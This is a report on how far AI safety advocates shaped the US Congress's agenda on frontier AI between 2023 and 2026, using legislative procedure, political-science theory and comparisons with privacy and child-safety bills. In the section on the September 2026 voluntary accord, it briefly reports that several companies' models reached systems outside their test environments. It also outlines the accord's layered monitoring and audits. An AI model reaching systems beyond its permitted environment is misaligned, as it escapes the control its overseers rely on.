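# Judging safety advocates' influence on Congress's AI agenda when no frontier AI law has passed, 2023 to 2026

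## How Congress works, who the advocates are, and where AI law stood in December 2026

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject in the United States Congress in 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then members have held hearings and closed forums, published two long policy documents and introduced a string of bills on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. By early December 2026 none of those bills had become law, and no federal statute imposed duties such as testing, incident reporting or audits on the companies that develop frontier models.

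Safety advocates are people and groups outside the AI companies whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They testified, attended the forums, commented on drafts and backed bills. The lack of a law is weak evidence about whether this work mattered, because most bills fail regardless of who supports them. Judging the advocates' influence fairly requires knowing where a bill can stall and who else was trying to influence it.

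### The path of a bill

A bill starts when a member of either chamber introduces it. Introducing a bill doesn't commit any other member to supporting it, and most bills get no further. Before introducing a bill, members often release a framework of a few pages or a "discussion draft" to find out who objects, so a count of congressional activity can include the same proposal several times. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require audits and incident reports from frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft by early June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewrite without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's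 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

After a bill is introduced, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to act on it. The chair can call a hearing, where outside witnesses testify, but a hearing need not concern any particular bill. The chair can also schedule a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A chair gives up very little by holding a hearing. A markup is much better evidence that a bill has support, because members have to vote.

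Both chambers must then pass the same text. The House needs a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

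The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law of December 2026, went from introduction to signature in about three months. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and passed it 62 to 33 ten days later. In the House, Republican leaders first had to win a procedural vote in which only one Democrat sided with them. The House then passed the bill 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. President Donald Trump signed it on 3 December.

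Congress has two ways round the usual obstacles. Budget measures can pass the Senate by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into such a bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that it enacts nearly every year. The main one is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law on federal AI research, was enacted as part of the defence bill in January 2021, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). Text from a bill that failed on its own but became law inside another bill is called a hitchhiker provision, and a search limited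 to standalone laws will miss it.

A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end of it dies. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors of the 2025 and 2026 bills will have to reintroduce them.

### Preemption

Several states have AI laws, and a federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same matter. Almost every federal AI proposal since 2025 has involved an argument about preemption. Congress can write a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November rewrite turns that clause into a floor.

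The technology industry generally wants one national standard. Safety advocates mostly resist preemption unless a strong federal rule comes with it, because their proposals have done best in state law. So far the executive branch has done most of the pushing for preemption, through an executive order, a framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

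### Who counts as a safety advocate

The organisations below come up most often in the congressional story. Some want to halt the most advanced AI development, and others want rules that would let it continue under supervision.

| Organisation | What it is | What it has mainly asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit dating from 2014 | A six-month pause on the largest training runs (open letter, March 2023); later, binding safety standards |
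| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research nonprofit in Berkeley, dating from 2000 | An international halt to work towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans across the board |
| Center for AI Safety | Research nonprofit in San Francisco with a separate lobbying arm | Recognition of extinction risk (statement of May 2023); safety duties for frontier developers |
| Center for AI Policy | Washington lobbying group, active from 2023 until it closed in 2025 | Federal licensing of frontier models |
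| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Washington advocacy group under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman | Safety and transparency rules, with a wider agenda on technology policy |
| Encode | Youth-led group that began in 2020 with algorithmic bias | Transparency and accountability for developers |
| ControlAI | Campaign group that began in London | A ban on superintelligence |

The advocates also include independent academics, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who have both testified. New groups keep forming. One, Irreplaceable, started a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December 2026 for a halt to all frontier development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The same report quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier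 developer.

Because the groups disagree, a bill's progress can be a gain for some and a disappointment for others. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared in June, one safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", Roll Call reported.

Three other camps want some of the same things for different reasons, and it is easy to credit one with another's work.

The first is the AI companies. Some of their leaders give warnings that are hard to distinguish from the advocates' own. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four. But these executives have products to sell, are subject to regulation, and have direct access to the White House, so this report counts their statements separately. The companies also disagree with one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for leading firms to slow down, while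 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia played down the concern.

Civil-rights and privacy groups form another camp, concerned mainly with surveillance, discrimination and consumer harm. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued against each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. This put it on the same side as safety advocates, though it does not share their main concern.

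China hawks are lawmakers and groups who mainly want to limit China's military and technological power. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has sponsored bills to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some safety advocates also support chip controls, because chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor.

This report defines safety advocates by their main concern, which leaves some awkward cases. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan in November 2026 that would let the government stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Many safety advocates want the same thing, but the group has a general political agenda, so it falls outside the definition.

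### The main episodes since May 2023

Two decisions in California appear in the list because the federal fight over preemption turns largely on state laws of that kind.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposes licences for powerful models |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk; company heads sign it |
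| 21 July 2023 | The Biden White House announces voluntary commitments from seven AI companies |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio, Russell and Amodei testify to the same subcommittee |
| 13 September to 6 December 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer holds nine closed AI Insight Forums |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order that includes reporting duties for frontier developers |
| 15 May 2024 | Schumer and three colleagues publish the Senate AI roadmap |
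| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state frontier safety bill |
| 17 December 2024 | The House AI task force publishes its report, with 89 recommendations by the House Science Committee's count |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on his first day back in office |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate strips the moratorium on state AI laws, 99 to 1 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
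| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes its framework for federal AI legislation |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six executives sign a voluntary safety accord |
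| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| 3 December 2026 | Trump signs the permitting law; the last committee chair agrees to chip-export measures in the defence bill |

### The position in early December 2026

In mid-September Congress was still far from agreeing on safeguards, and Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By 4 December AP reported that more bills and drafts were circulating, some bipartisan, but that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final text.

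The federal government's main response to frontier risk that autumn was voluntary. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. AP's December report names Altman instead of Brockman, apparently by mistake. No safety organisation signed.

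The accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend) during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Hours earlier, Trump had promised not to support "guardrails", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed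 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Safety advocates had long asked for outside audits, so the accord may partly reflect their influence, but its timing suggests at least as strongly that it was a response to incidents at the AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside the test environment, and the accord specifically addresses models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The Biden White House had used the same method in July 2023, according to a fact sheet on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

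The permitting law is the only major statute of the period with AI terms, and those terms concern electricity. AP reported at the signing that federal regulators will require new data centres, where companies train and run AI models, to have plans to pay for the extra power they need or to build their own supply. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimated that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy. Most of the rest of the law concerns environmental review and limits on lawsuits against construction projects. None of the terms that AP, CBS News and Edwards describe requires an AI developer to test a model, report an incident or submit to an audit.

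The law does count against the explanation that Congress passed no frontier legislation because it was too divided to pass anything difficult. It passed even though it split the Democrats and their House leaders voted against it. But it had advantages that no frontier bill had, with support from the president, labour unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel companies. Three months also understates the effort, since earlier permitting bills from Senator Joe Manchin had failed in 2022 and 2024.

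Democrats won at least 259 House seats, with three races still open (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026), and from January 2027 they will hold 56 Senate seats, up from 47. They can lose 41 of their own members in the House and still pass a bill, but in the Senate they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A frontier law before 2029 therefore depends mostly on whether Trump will sign one. He said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but he then signed the permitting bill and praised its Democratic sponsors by name.

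Public concern about AI played some part in the result, though it is unclear how much of that concern was about catastrophic risk. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed that day restricted data centres, not models. In a September AP-NORC poll, which came closer to the advocates' concern, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

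As members prepared for the new Congress, more than two dozen joined a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, who was in line to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, won a House seat. Trahan was considering whether to go ahead with her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

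## What counts as influence when no law passes

People who follow AI policy often say that safety advocates "shaped the agenda" in Congress. That claim is too vague to check, because it could mean anything from a seat at a hearing to a clause in a bill. Splitting it into five narrower claims makes it testable.

| Kind of influence | The claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
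| Access | Members of Congress or their staff heard the advocates | Witness lists, forum invitations, records of meetings |
| Adoption | Officials put the advocates' idea into a report, roadmap or framework | The advocates proposed the idea first, and other groups were not already asking for it |
| Text | Drafters reused the advocates' provision in a bill | Matching wording, especially unusual definitions or thresholds; earlier drafts and correspondence |
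| Timing | Congress acted sooner than it would have otherwise | Members used a prepared proposal soon after an incident; similar issues without organised advocates took longer |
| Blocking | Advocates stopped Congress from passing something worse | The measure had enough support to pass, and members changed their position after advocates lobbied them |

Access is the easiest of these to document, but a member can listen to a witness and then do nothing. Timing and blocking are the hardest, because both depend on a comparison with something that never happened. No frontier law had passed as of early December 2026, so a claim about timing must either concern a smaller step, such as the date of a first bill, or be a forecast. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, but senators often join the winning side once they know how a vote will go, so the tally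 isn't evidence of who changed the outcome.

### Kingdon's account of agendas

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the standard reason to expect influence long before a law passes. In 1984 he described federal policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, policymakers' attention shifts from one problem to the next, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts slowly develop solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power in Congress. Major change becomes possible when the streams briefly come together, which Kingdon called a window. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), most windows close before anyone uses them.

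Attention shifts much faster than anyone can write a workable remedy, so the remedy has to exist beforehand. Advocates spend years on what Kingdon called softening up. They have lunch with staff, circulate papers, testify, draft bills and revise their proposals in response to objections. A proposal has a better chance if it is technically feasible, fits the values of specialists, has a tolerable cost and looks acceptable to the public and elected officials. Policymakers may also lose interest in a problem unless they know a solution exists. On this account, a hearing in 2023 could contribute to a law many years later.

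*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that later scholars divided the policy window in two. In the agenda window, advocates and other promoters connect a problem to a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal has to overcome vetoes and the balance of seats between parties, often with help from different people who are skilled at building coalitions. Safety advocates could have done well in the agenda window from 2023 to 2026 and still have had no law, because a president opposed to regulation stood in the way of a decision.

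Signé also reports a finding by Schiff (2024) that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention when people were discussing AI's economic effects, but not when they were discussing its ethics. Catastrophic risk doesn't fit clearly into either category, so the finding suggests only that general public worry about AI may not become congressional interest in frontier models.

Kingdon's account can be used to excuse any failure, because supporters of a bill that dies can always say they were softening up Congress for the next one. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether the streams are too loose a metaphor for identifying causes precisely.

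### The sceptical case

The American political scientist Murray Edelman thought governments often satisfy worried people with symbols. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished an interest in resources (goods or freedom to act) from an interest in symbols that reassure people a threat is under control. He argued that large, unorganised groups tend to receive the symbols and go quiet, while small, organised groups get the resources. Edelman developed the argument in a 1964 book, and Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes his claim in it that the provisions with the least effect on resources get the most publicity.

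Edelman was writing about business regulation that Congress had already enacted. Applying his argument to hearings stretches it, but reasonably, since a televised hearing can reassure people with much less effort than passing a statute. The voluntary accord of September 2026, which has no penalties, is closer to what he described. Safety advocates differ from the losers he described, though, because they are few, organised and well informed, and are unlikely to mistake a hearing for a law.

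Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power" that people can exercise power by winning a vote or by keeping politics to safe issues, so that no vote takes place. A Salt Lake Community College textbook treats the essay as the origin of a "second dimension" of power. In its crude form the idea doesn't fit AI, because senators discussed extinction risk openly in 2023. A narrower form might fit, since Congress could talk about catastrophe at length while proposals for licences or shutdown powers never reach a markup. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that their approach doesn't help anyone study power empirically. The AI case illustrates the difficulty, because a bill without a markup looks the same from outside whether a company lobbied the chair, the chair disliked the bill or the committee ran out of time.

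There is better data behind the suspicion that hearings substitute for lawmaking. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, classified 21,830 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all that Congress held. Only 44% examined a proposed solution, and the rest looked at a problem or at how an existing policy was working. In science and technology the share was 31%, and it fell faster than in any other subject. The data end well before the AI hearings, but they suggest that Congress would have held many hearings on a new technology without examining a proposed solution, even if there had been no safety advocates.

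What members say at hearings also depends on how much power they have. Park, in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, scored statements from 12,820 House hearings by how far members were sending a political message instead of seeking information. Members of the minority party grandstanded more, especially when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans controlled both, so what House Democrats said about AI in those years is weaker evidence that they were preparing to legislate. Park's scores are relative, so they don't measure how common grandstanding is overall.

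In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue that committee chairs use hearings without a bill to claim new issues and push rival committees into acting. Strict rules govern which committee may consider which bill, but chairs have more freedom with other hearings, and ambitious chairs take advantage of it. Selin (2023), in *Keeping Tabs on the Executive*, argues that gathering information takes effort, so doing it can signal that legislators are willing to work for policy change. By that measure, Schumer's nine forums are somewhat better evidence of such willingness than a single hearing, because they took more of his time.

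Hearings can also have effects when no law passes. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) found that federal agencies made fewer improper payments after congressional hearings, although the decline was small compared with the problem.

Kingdon's followers and the sceptics would both expect many hearings and no statute in the first few years, so that pattern alone, from 2023 to 2026, doesn't show which is right. They differ on the details. If advocates were softening up Congress, we should see proposals become more specific over time, the same provisions return in new bills with fewer objections and wider sponsorship, and members turn to a prepared draft after an incident. If the hearings were mostly symbolic, we should see members keep returning to the same problem, sponsors start afresh with each bill, the duties that would cost companies most disappear first, and incidents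 lead to another hearing or a voluntary pledge.

It can be hard to tell whether a proposal has become more acceptable or been watered down, because the first usually involves some of the second. A useful check is whether the remaining text would still require a developer to do anything it wasn't already doing.

### Testing a claim with process tracing

Process tracing is a method for judging what caused a single event from the traces it left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, two of which matter most. A hoop test looks for a clue that must be present if the claim is true. If the clue is missing, the claim is rejected, but finding it shows only that the claim is still possible. A smoking-gun test looks for a clue that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. Finding one confirms the claim, while failing to find one weakens it only somewhat, since true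 claims often leave no such trace.

Collier's other two tests are the straw in the wind, which makes an explanation slightly more or less likely, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, a site for people who assess programmes.

Newer versions of the method, which Collier recommends in a 2019 addendum, replace the yes-or-no tests with probabilities. An investigator estimates how likely a clue would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The investigator divides the first number by the second to get the clue's weight, then multiplies the earlier odds by that weight to get the new odds.

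In an invented example, an advocate submits a written statement for a Senate hearing in March, asking Congress to make frontier developers report serious incidents. In September, a senator introduces a bill with that requirement. The claim of influence is that the senator's staff drew on the statement when they wrote the bill.

The dates provide a hoop test. If the staff already had a finished draft in January, the claim fails. Suppose the earliest known draft dates from May. The claim survives, and the investigator starts at odds of one to three, or a 25% probability, given how many other sources the staff could have used.

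The shared idea is only weak evidence that the staff used the statement. The investigator estimates a 90% chance that the bill would require incident reports if the staff had used the statement, and a 60% chance if they hadn't, because plenty of people want such reports. The ratio of these estimates is 1.5, which raises the probability that the staff used the statement to 33%.

Next the investigator notices that both documents share an odd definition of a serious incident, as one lasting more than nine hours. Staff working from the statement might keep that definition 40% of the time, and staff who had never seen the statement might arrive at the same definition 2% of the time. The match is therefore 20 times as likely if staff worked from the statement, which raises the probability that they did to about 91%. If the definitions had differed, the probability would have fallen only to about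 23%.

The 2% may be too low. An aide may have described the plan to a friendly witness before the hearing, in which case the advocate got the definition from the senator's office. Both may also have copied it from someone else. If those possibilities raise the 2% to 20%, the weight falls to 2 and the probability to 50%. Mahoney argues more generally that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. Investigators should therefore look for earlier drafts, emails and the first appearance of a phrase anywhere before they rely on a match.

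### When several causes were each enough

Even a strong match would show only where the clause came from. Another group might have supplied a similar one a month later. Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that smoking-gun evidence supports one explanation without excluding others, and rival explanations of an event in Congress can easily all be true.

The question "would it have happened anyway?" fails to identify influence when any one of several causes would have been enough. If an advocacy campaign, a warning from a company chief and a serious incident would each have produced a Senate hearing alone, the hearing would still have happened without any one of them. The answer is yes for each, so the hearing appears to have no cause.

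If each of the three independently had a 60% chance of producing the hearing, the chance of a hearing would be 93.6% with the advocates' campaign and 84% without it. The campaign would have added just under 10 percentage points, compared with 60 if it had been the only cause. The opposite happens when several causes are all necessary, as a problem, a remedy and political will are in Kingdon's account. Removing any one of them prevents the law, so giving each one full credit counts the same law three times.

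It is better to ask narrower questions, such as whether, without the advocates, the hearing would have happened by the same date or the bill would have had the same clause. It also matters whether the causes were independent. Company heads signed the extinction statement of May 2023, but the Center for AI Safety published it, so without the advocates some of the company warnings would have been missing too.

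### The usual errors

Advocates have donors to satisfy, and several groups may each claim the decisive role in passing the same law. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. Advocates' own accounts are useful mainly for dates, names and drafts that others can check.

Hindsight makes a successful campaign look more skilful than it was. Teles and Schmitt compare the campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, substantial funding and some business support. Health reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mostly luck. Documents from before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight, because the people who wrote them didn't know who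 would win.

The last error is to treat testifying as proof of influence. Ban, Park and You found in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that partisan considerations affect whom committees turn to for information, so an invitation may reflect what a chair already wanted to hear. Dye predicts that academics will make up a larger share of expert witnesses while an issue is new, which would have helped researchers such as Bengio and Russell get invited in 2023 whatever their message. But a study of the environmental movement, summarised in LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, concluded that protests influenced which issues Congress took up, while testimony influenced the tools it chose. If the same holds for AI, any effect of the advocates' testimony is more likely to be visible in the details of bills than in the number of hearings.

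## Setting a base rate from privacy and children's online safety bills

The lack of a frontier AI law counts against safety advocates only if such a law had a real chance of passing. A base rate, meaning how often comparable proposals succeeded, gives a starting estimate of that chance. Deciding which proposals are comparable is hard, and the estimate can range from under 1% to over 40% depending on the choice.

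### The share of all bills that become law

The broadest comparison is with all the measures members introduce. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 365 of 17,823 measures as completed in the 117th Congress (2021 and 2022), or 2.0%, and 275 of 19,315 in the 118th (2023 and 2024), or 1.4%. These totals seem to include simple resolutions, which state one chamber's view and can't become law, so the share for actual bills was a little higher. MundoNow's *US Congress on Track to Be Least Productive* (2026) counts only bills and joint resolutions. By 2 October 2026 the 119th Congress had turned 120 of 16,823 into law, or 0.7% (the article gives 0.66%).

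That last figure will rise. In *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, DeSilver (2026) counted 121 laws by mid-October, compared with 106 at the same point in the 118th Congress. The 118th finished with 274, so it passed about 60% of its laws in its last eleven weeks. Even so, both Congresses were unusually unproductive. The 118th enacted fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Members were also introducing more bills, which lowers the percentage even if the number of laws stays the same. TribLive reported in March 2026 that they were on pace to introduce more than 23,000 in the 119th, the most since the late 1970s.

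A rate of 1% or 2% is too low for a bill with serious backing, because members introduce many bills mainly to state a position. For example, a bill to terminate the Department of Education was H.R. 899 in both the 118th and 119th Congresses. UCF's library guide *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* notes that bills typically have enough support to pass once leaders schedule them for the floor, so the odds of passage depend heavily on the stage a bill has reached. Applying the 1% rate to frontier bills would excuse almost any failure. Earlier frontier bills are also a poor comparison on their own, because there are few of them and none has passed.

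A better comparison class shares the features that make frontier AI bills hard to pass. These bills would put new federal duties on large technology companies, have had some support in both parties, and have organised campaigns for and against them. The class must also include bills that passed, or the base rate is bound to be zero. Privacy and children's online safety bills fit reasonably well, though they were probably easier to pass, because millions of parents and internet users have experienced the harms directly, while most catastrophic harms from AI haven't happened.

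### Federal privacy law

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of information, such as health and credit records, but no general one on what companies may do with personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection regulator, asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000. The Obama White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and published a draft bill in 2015. Congress passed neither. California enacted a privacy law in 2018, and many companies that had been content without a federal law began to want one that would override state laws.

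Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The senior members of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote it with the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue after a delay. Republicans wanted to override state laws and Democrats wanted individuals to be able to sue, so each party accepted something it disliked. The House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on 20 July.

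The bill never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, said in September that it didn't guarantee the protections Californians already had. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Either could have stopped the bill alone, though neither had a vote in the committee that approved it almost unanimously.

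Cantwell tried again in April 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act offered roughly the same compromise, overriding state laws but letting individuals sue. In June the drafters removed sections on discrimination and automated decisions, and civil-rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup on 27 June, shortly before it was due to start, and retired from Congress at the end of the year.

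The latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, dropped the exchange. House Republicans introduced it on 22 April 2026 after consulting more than 170 stakeholders, according to Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*. It would broadly override state privacy laws, have the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it, and allow no private lawsuits. A company would get at least 45 days to correct a violation before they could act.

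The bill had a subcommittee hearing on 3 June. The Business Software Alliance and the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce supported it, while EPIC called its protections weak, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Data Privacy Bill* (2026). The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Jan Schakowsky, complained that Republicans had not included her party, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (2026).

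Private lawsuits divide the parties because they make privacy laws expensive to break. Legal Newsline's *SECURE Data Act offers 'clear, enforceable' privacy rules*, which takes the business side, cites Illinois, where a law on fingerprints and face scans has led to thousands of lawsuits and very large payouts from Meta and Google. Companies see this as a reason to ban such suits, while privacy groups see it as evidence that they work.

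The privacy record fits poorly with Kingdon's idea of softening up. The 2022 bill had the support of leaders in both parties, the 2024 draft lost supporters during revisions, and the 2026 bill began as a Republican project. Meanwhile, states passed their own laws, and by June 2026 the SECURE Data Act could draw on those of 20 states, Broadband Breakfast reported. Privacy advocates had clearly changed American law by then, but a count of federal statutes would not reflect that influence.

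### Children's safety and children's privacy

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't contribute to specified harms to minors, such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. Parents whose children had died became its best-known campaigners.

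Civil-liberties and LGBTQ groups objected that officials could use the duty to pressure platforms into removing lawful material. In response, the sponsors narrowed the duty and took its enforcement away from state attorneys general, which led several LGBTQ groups to drop their opposition. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. The House committee approved an amended version that September, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said he supported the bill's aim but worried about free speech.

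The same Senate vote covered an update to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires parental consent before websites collect personal data from children under 13. Senators Ed Markey and Bill Cassidy had proposed the update in 2021. It would extend protection to teenagers up to 16 and ban advertising targeted at them or at younger children. Like KOSA, it stalled in the House. The FTC tightened its rules under the 1998 law in 2025, but it can't raise the age limit Congress set. In mid-2026 the limit was still 13, and the SECURE Data Act would have covered teenagers differently, by requiring parental consent for the use of their data, according to Mondaq.

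Both chambers took up children's online safety again in 2026. The House passed its package 267 to 117 on 29 June without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It would instead require platforms to maintain reasonable policies to address certain harms. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Blumenthal and Blackburn refused to support any bill without the duty. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that kept it (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

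On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass that version by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and one of the three who had voted no in 2024, blocked it. He argued that the duty would encourage platforms to take down constitutionally protected material. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both chambers' bills on similar grounds. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, which lets states keep stronger laws, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Blumenthal and Blackburn had first introduced the bill almost five years earlier.

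The role of industry lobbying is harder to establish. NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Meta and Google, campaigned against KOSA, while Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. Some objections from House leaders resembled NetChoice's, but members of Congress can object to a speech rule without being lobbied, and lobbying isn't needed to explain Paul's opposition.

The parents have also had results outside Congress. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to about $17 billion with most of the states, subject to court approval. It would also place new restrictions on how minors use Meta's platforms. State attorneys general won the settlement through litigation, so the parents can claim only part of the credit. One of the parents, Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, told Connecticut Public (*After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online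 safety*, 2026) that legislation was still necessary because companies don't act unless forced.

### The bills that passed quickly

Congress can pass technology legislation quickly, as it did with the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, eleven months after it was first introduced. Norman Ornstein, a political scientist who has observed Congress for decades, counts it among the few achievements of the 119th Congress. In *Report Card for the 119th Congress*, Ornstein (2026) still gives that Congress's legislative output a D-minus and calls the grade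 generous.

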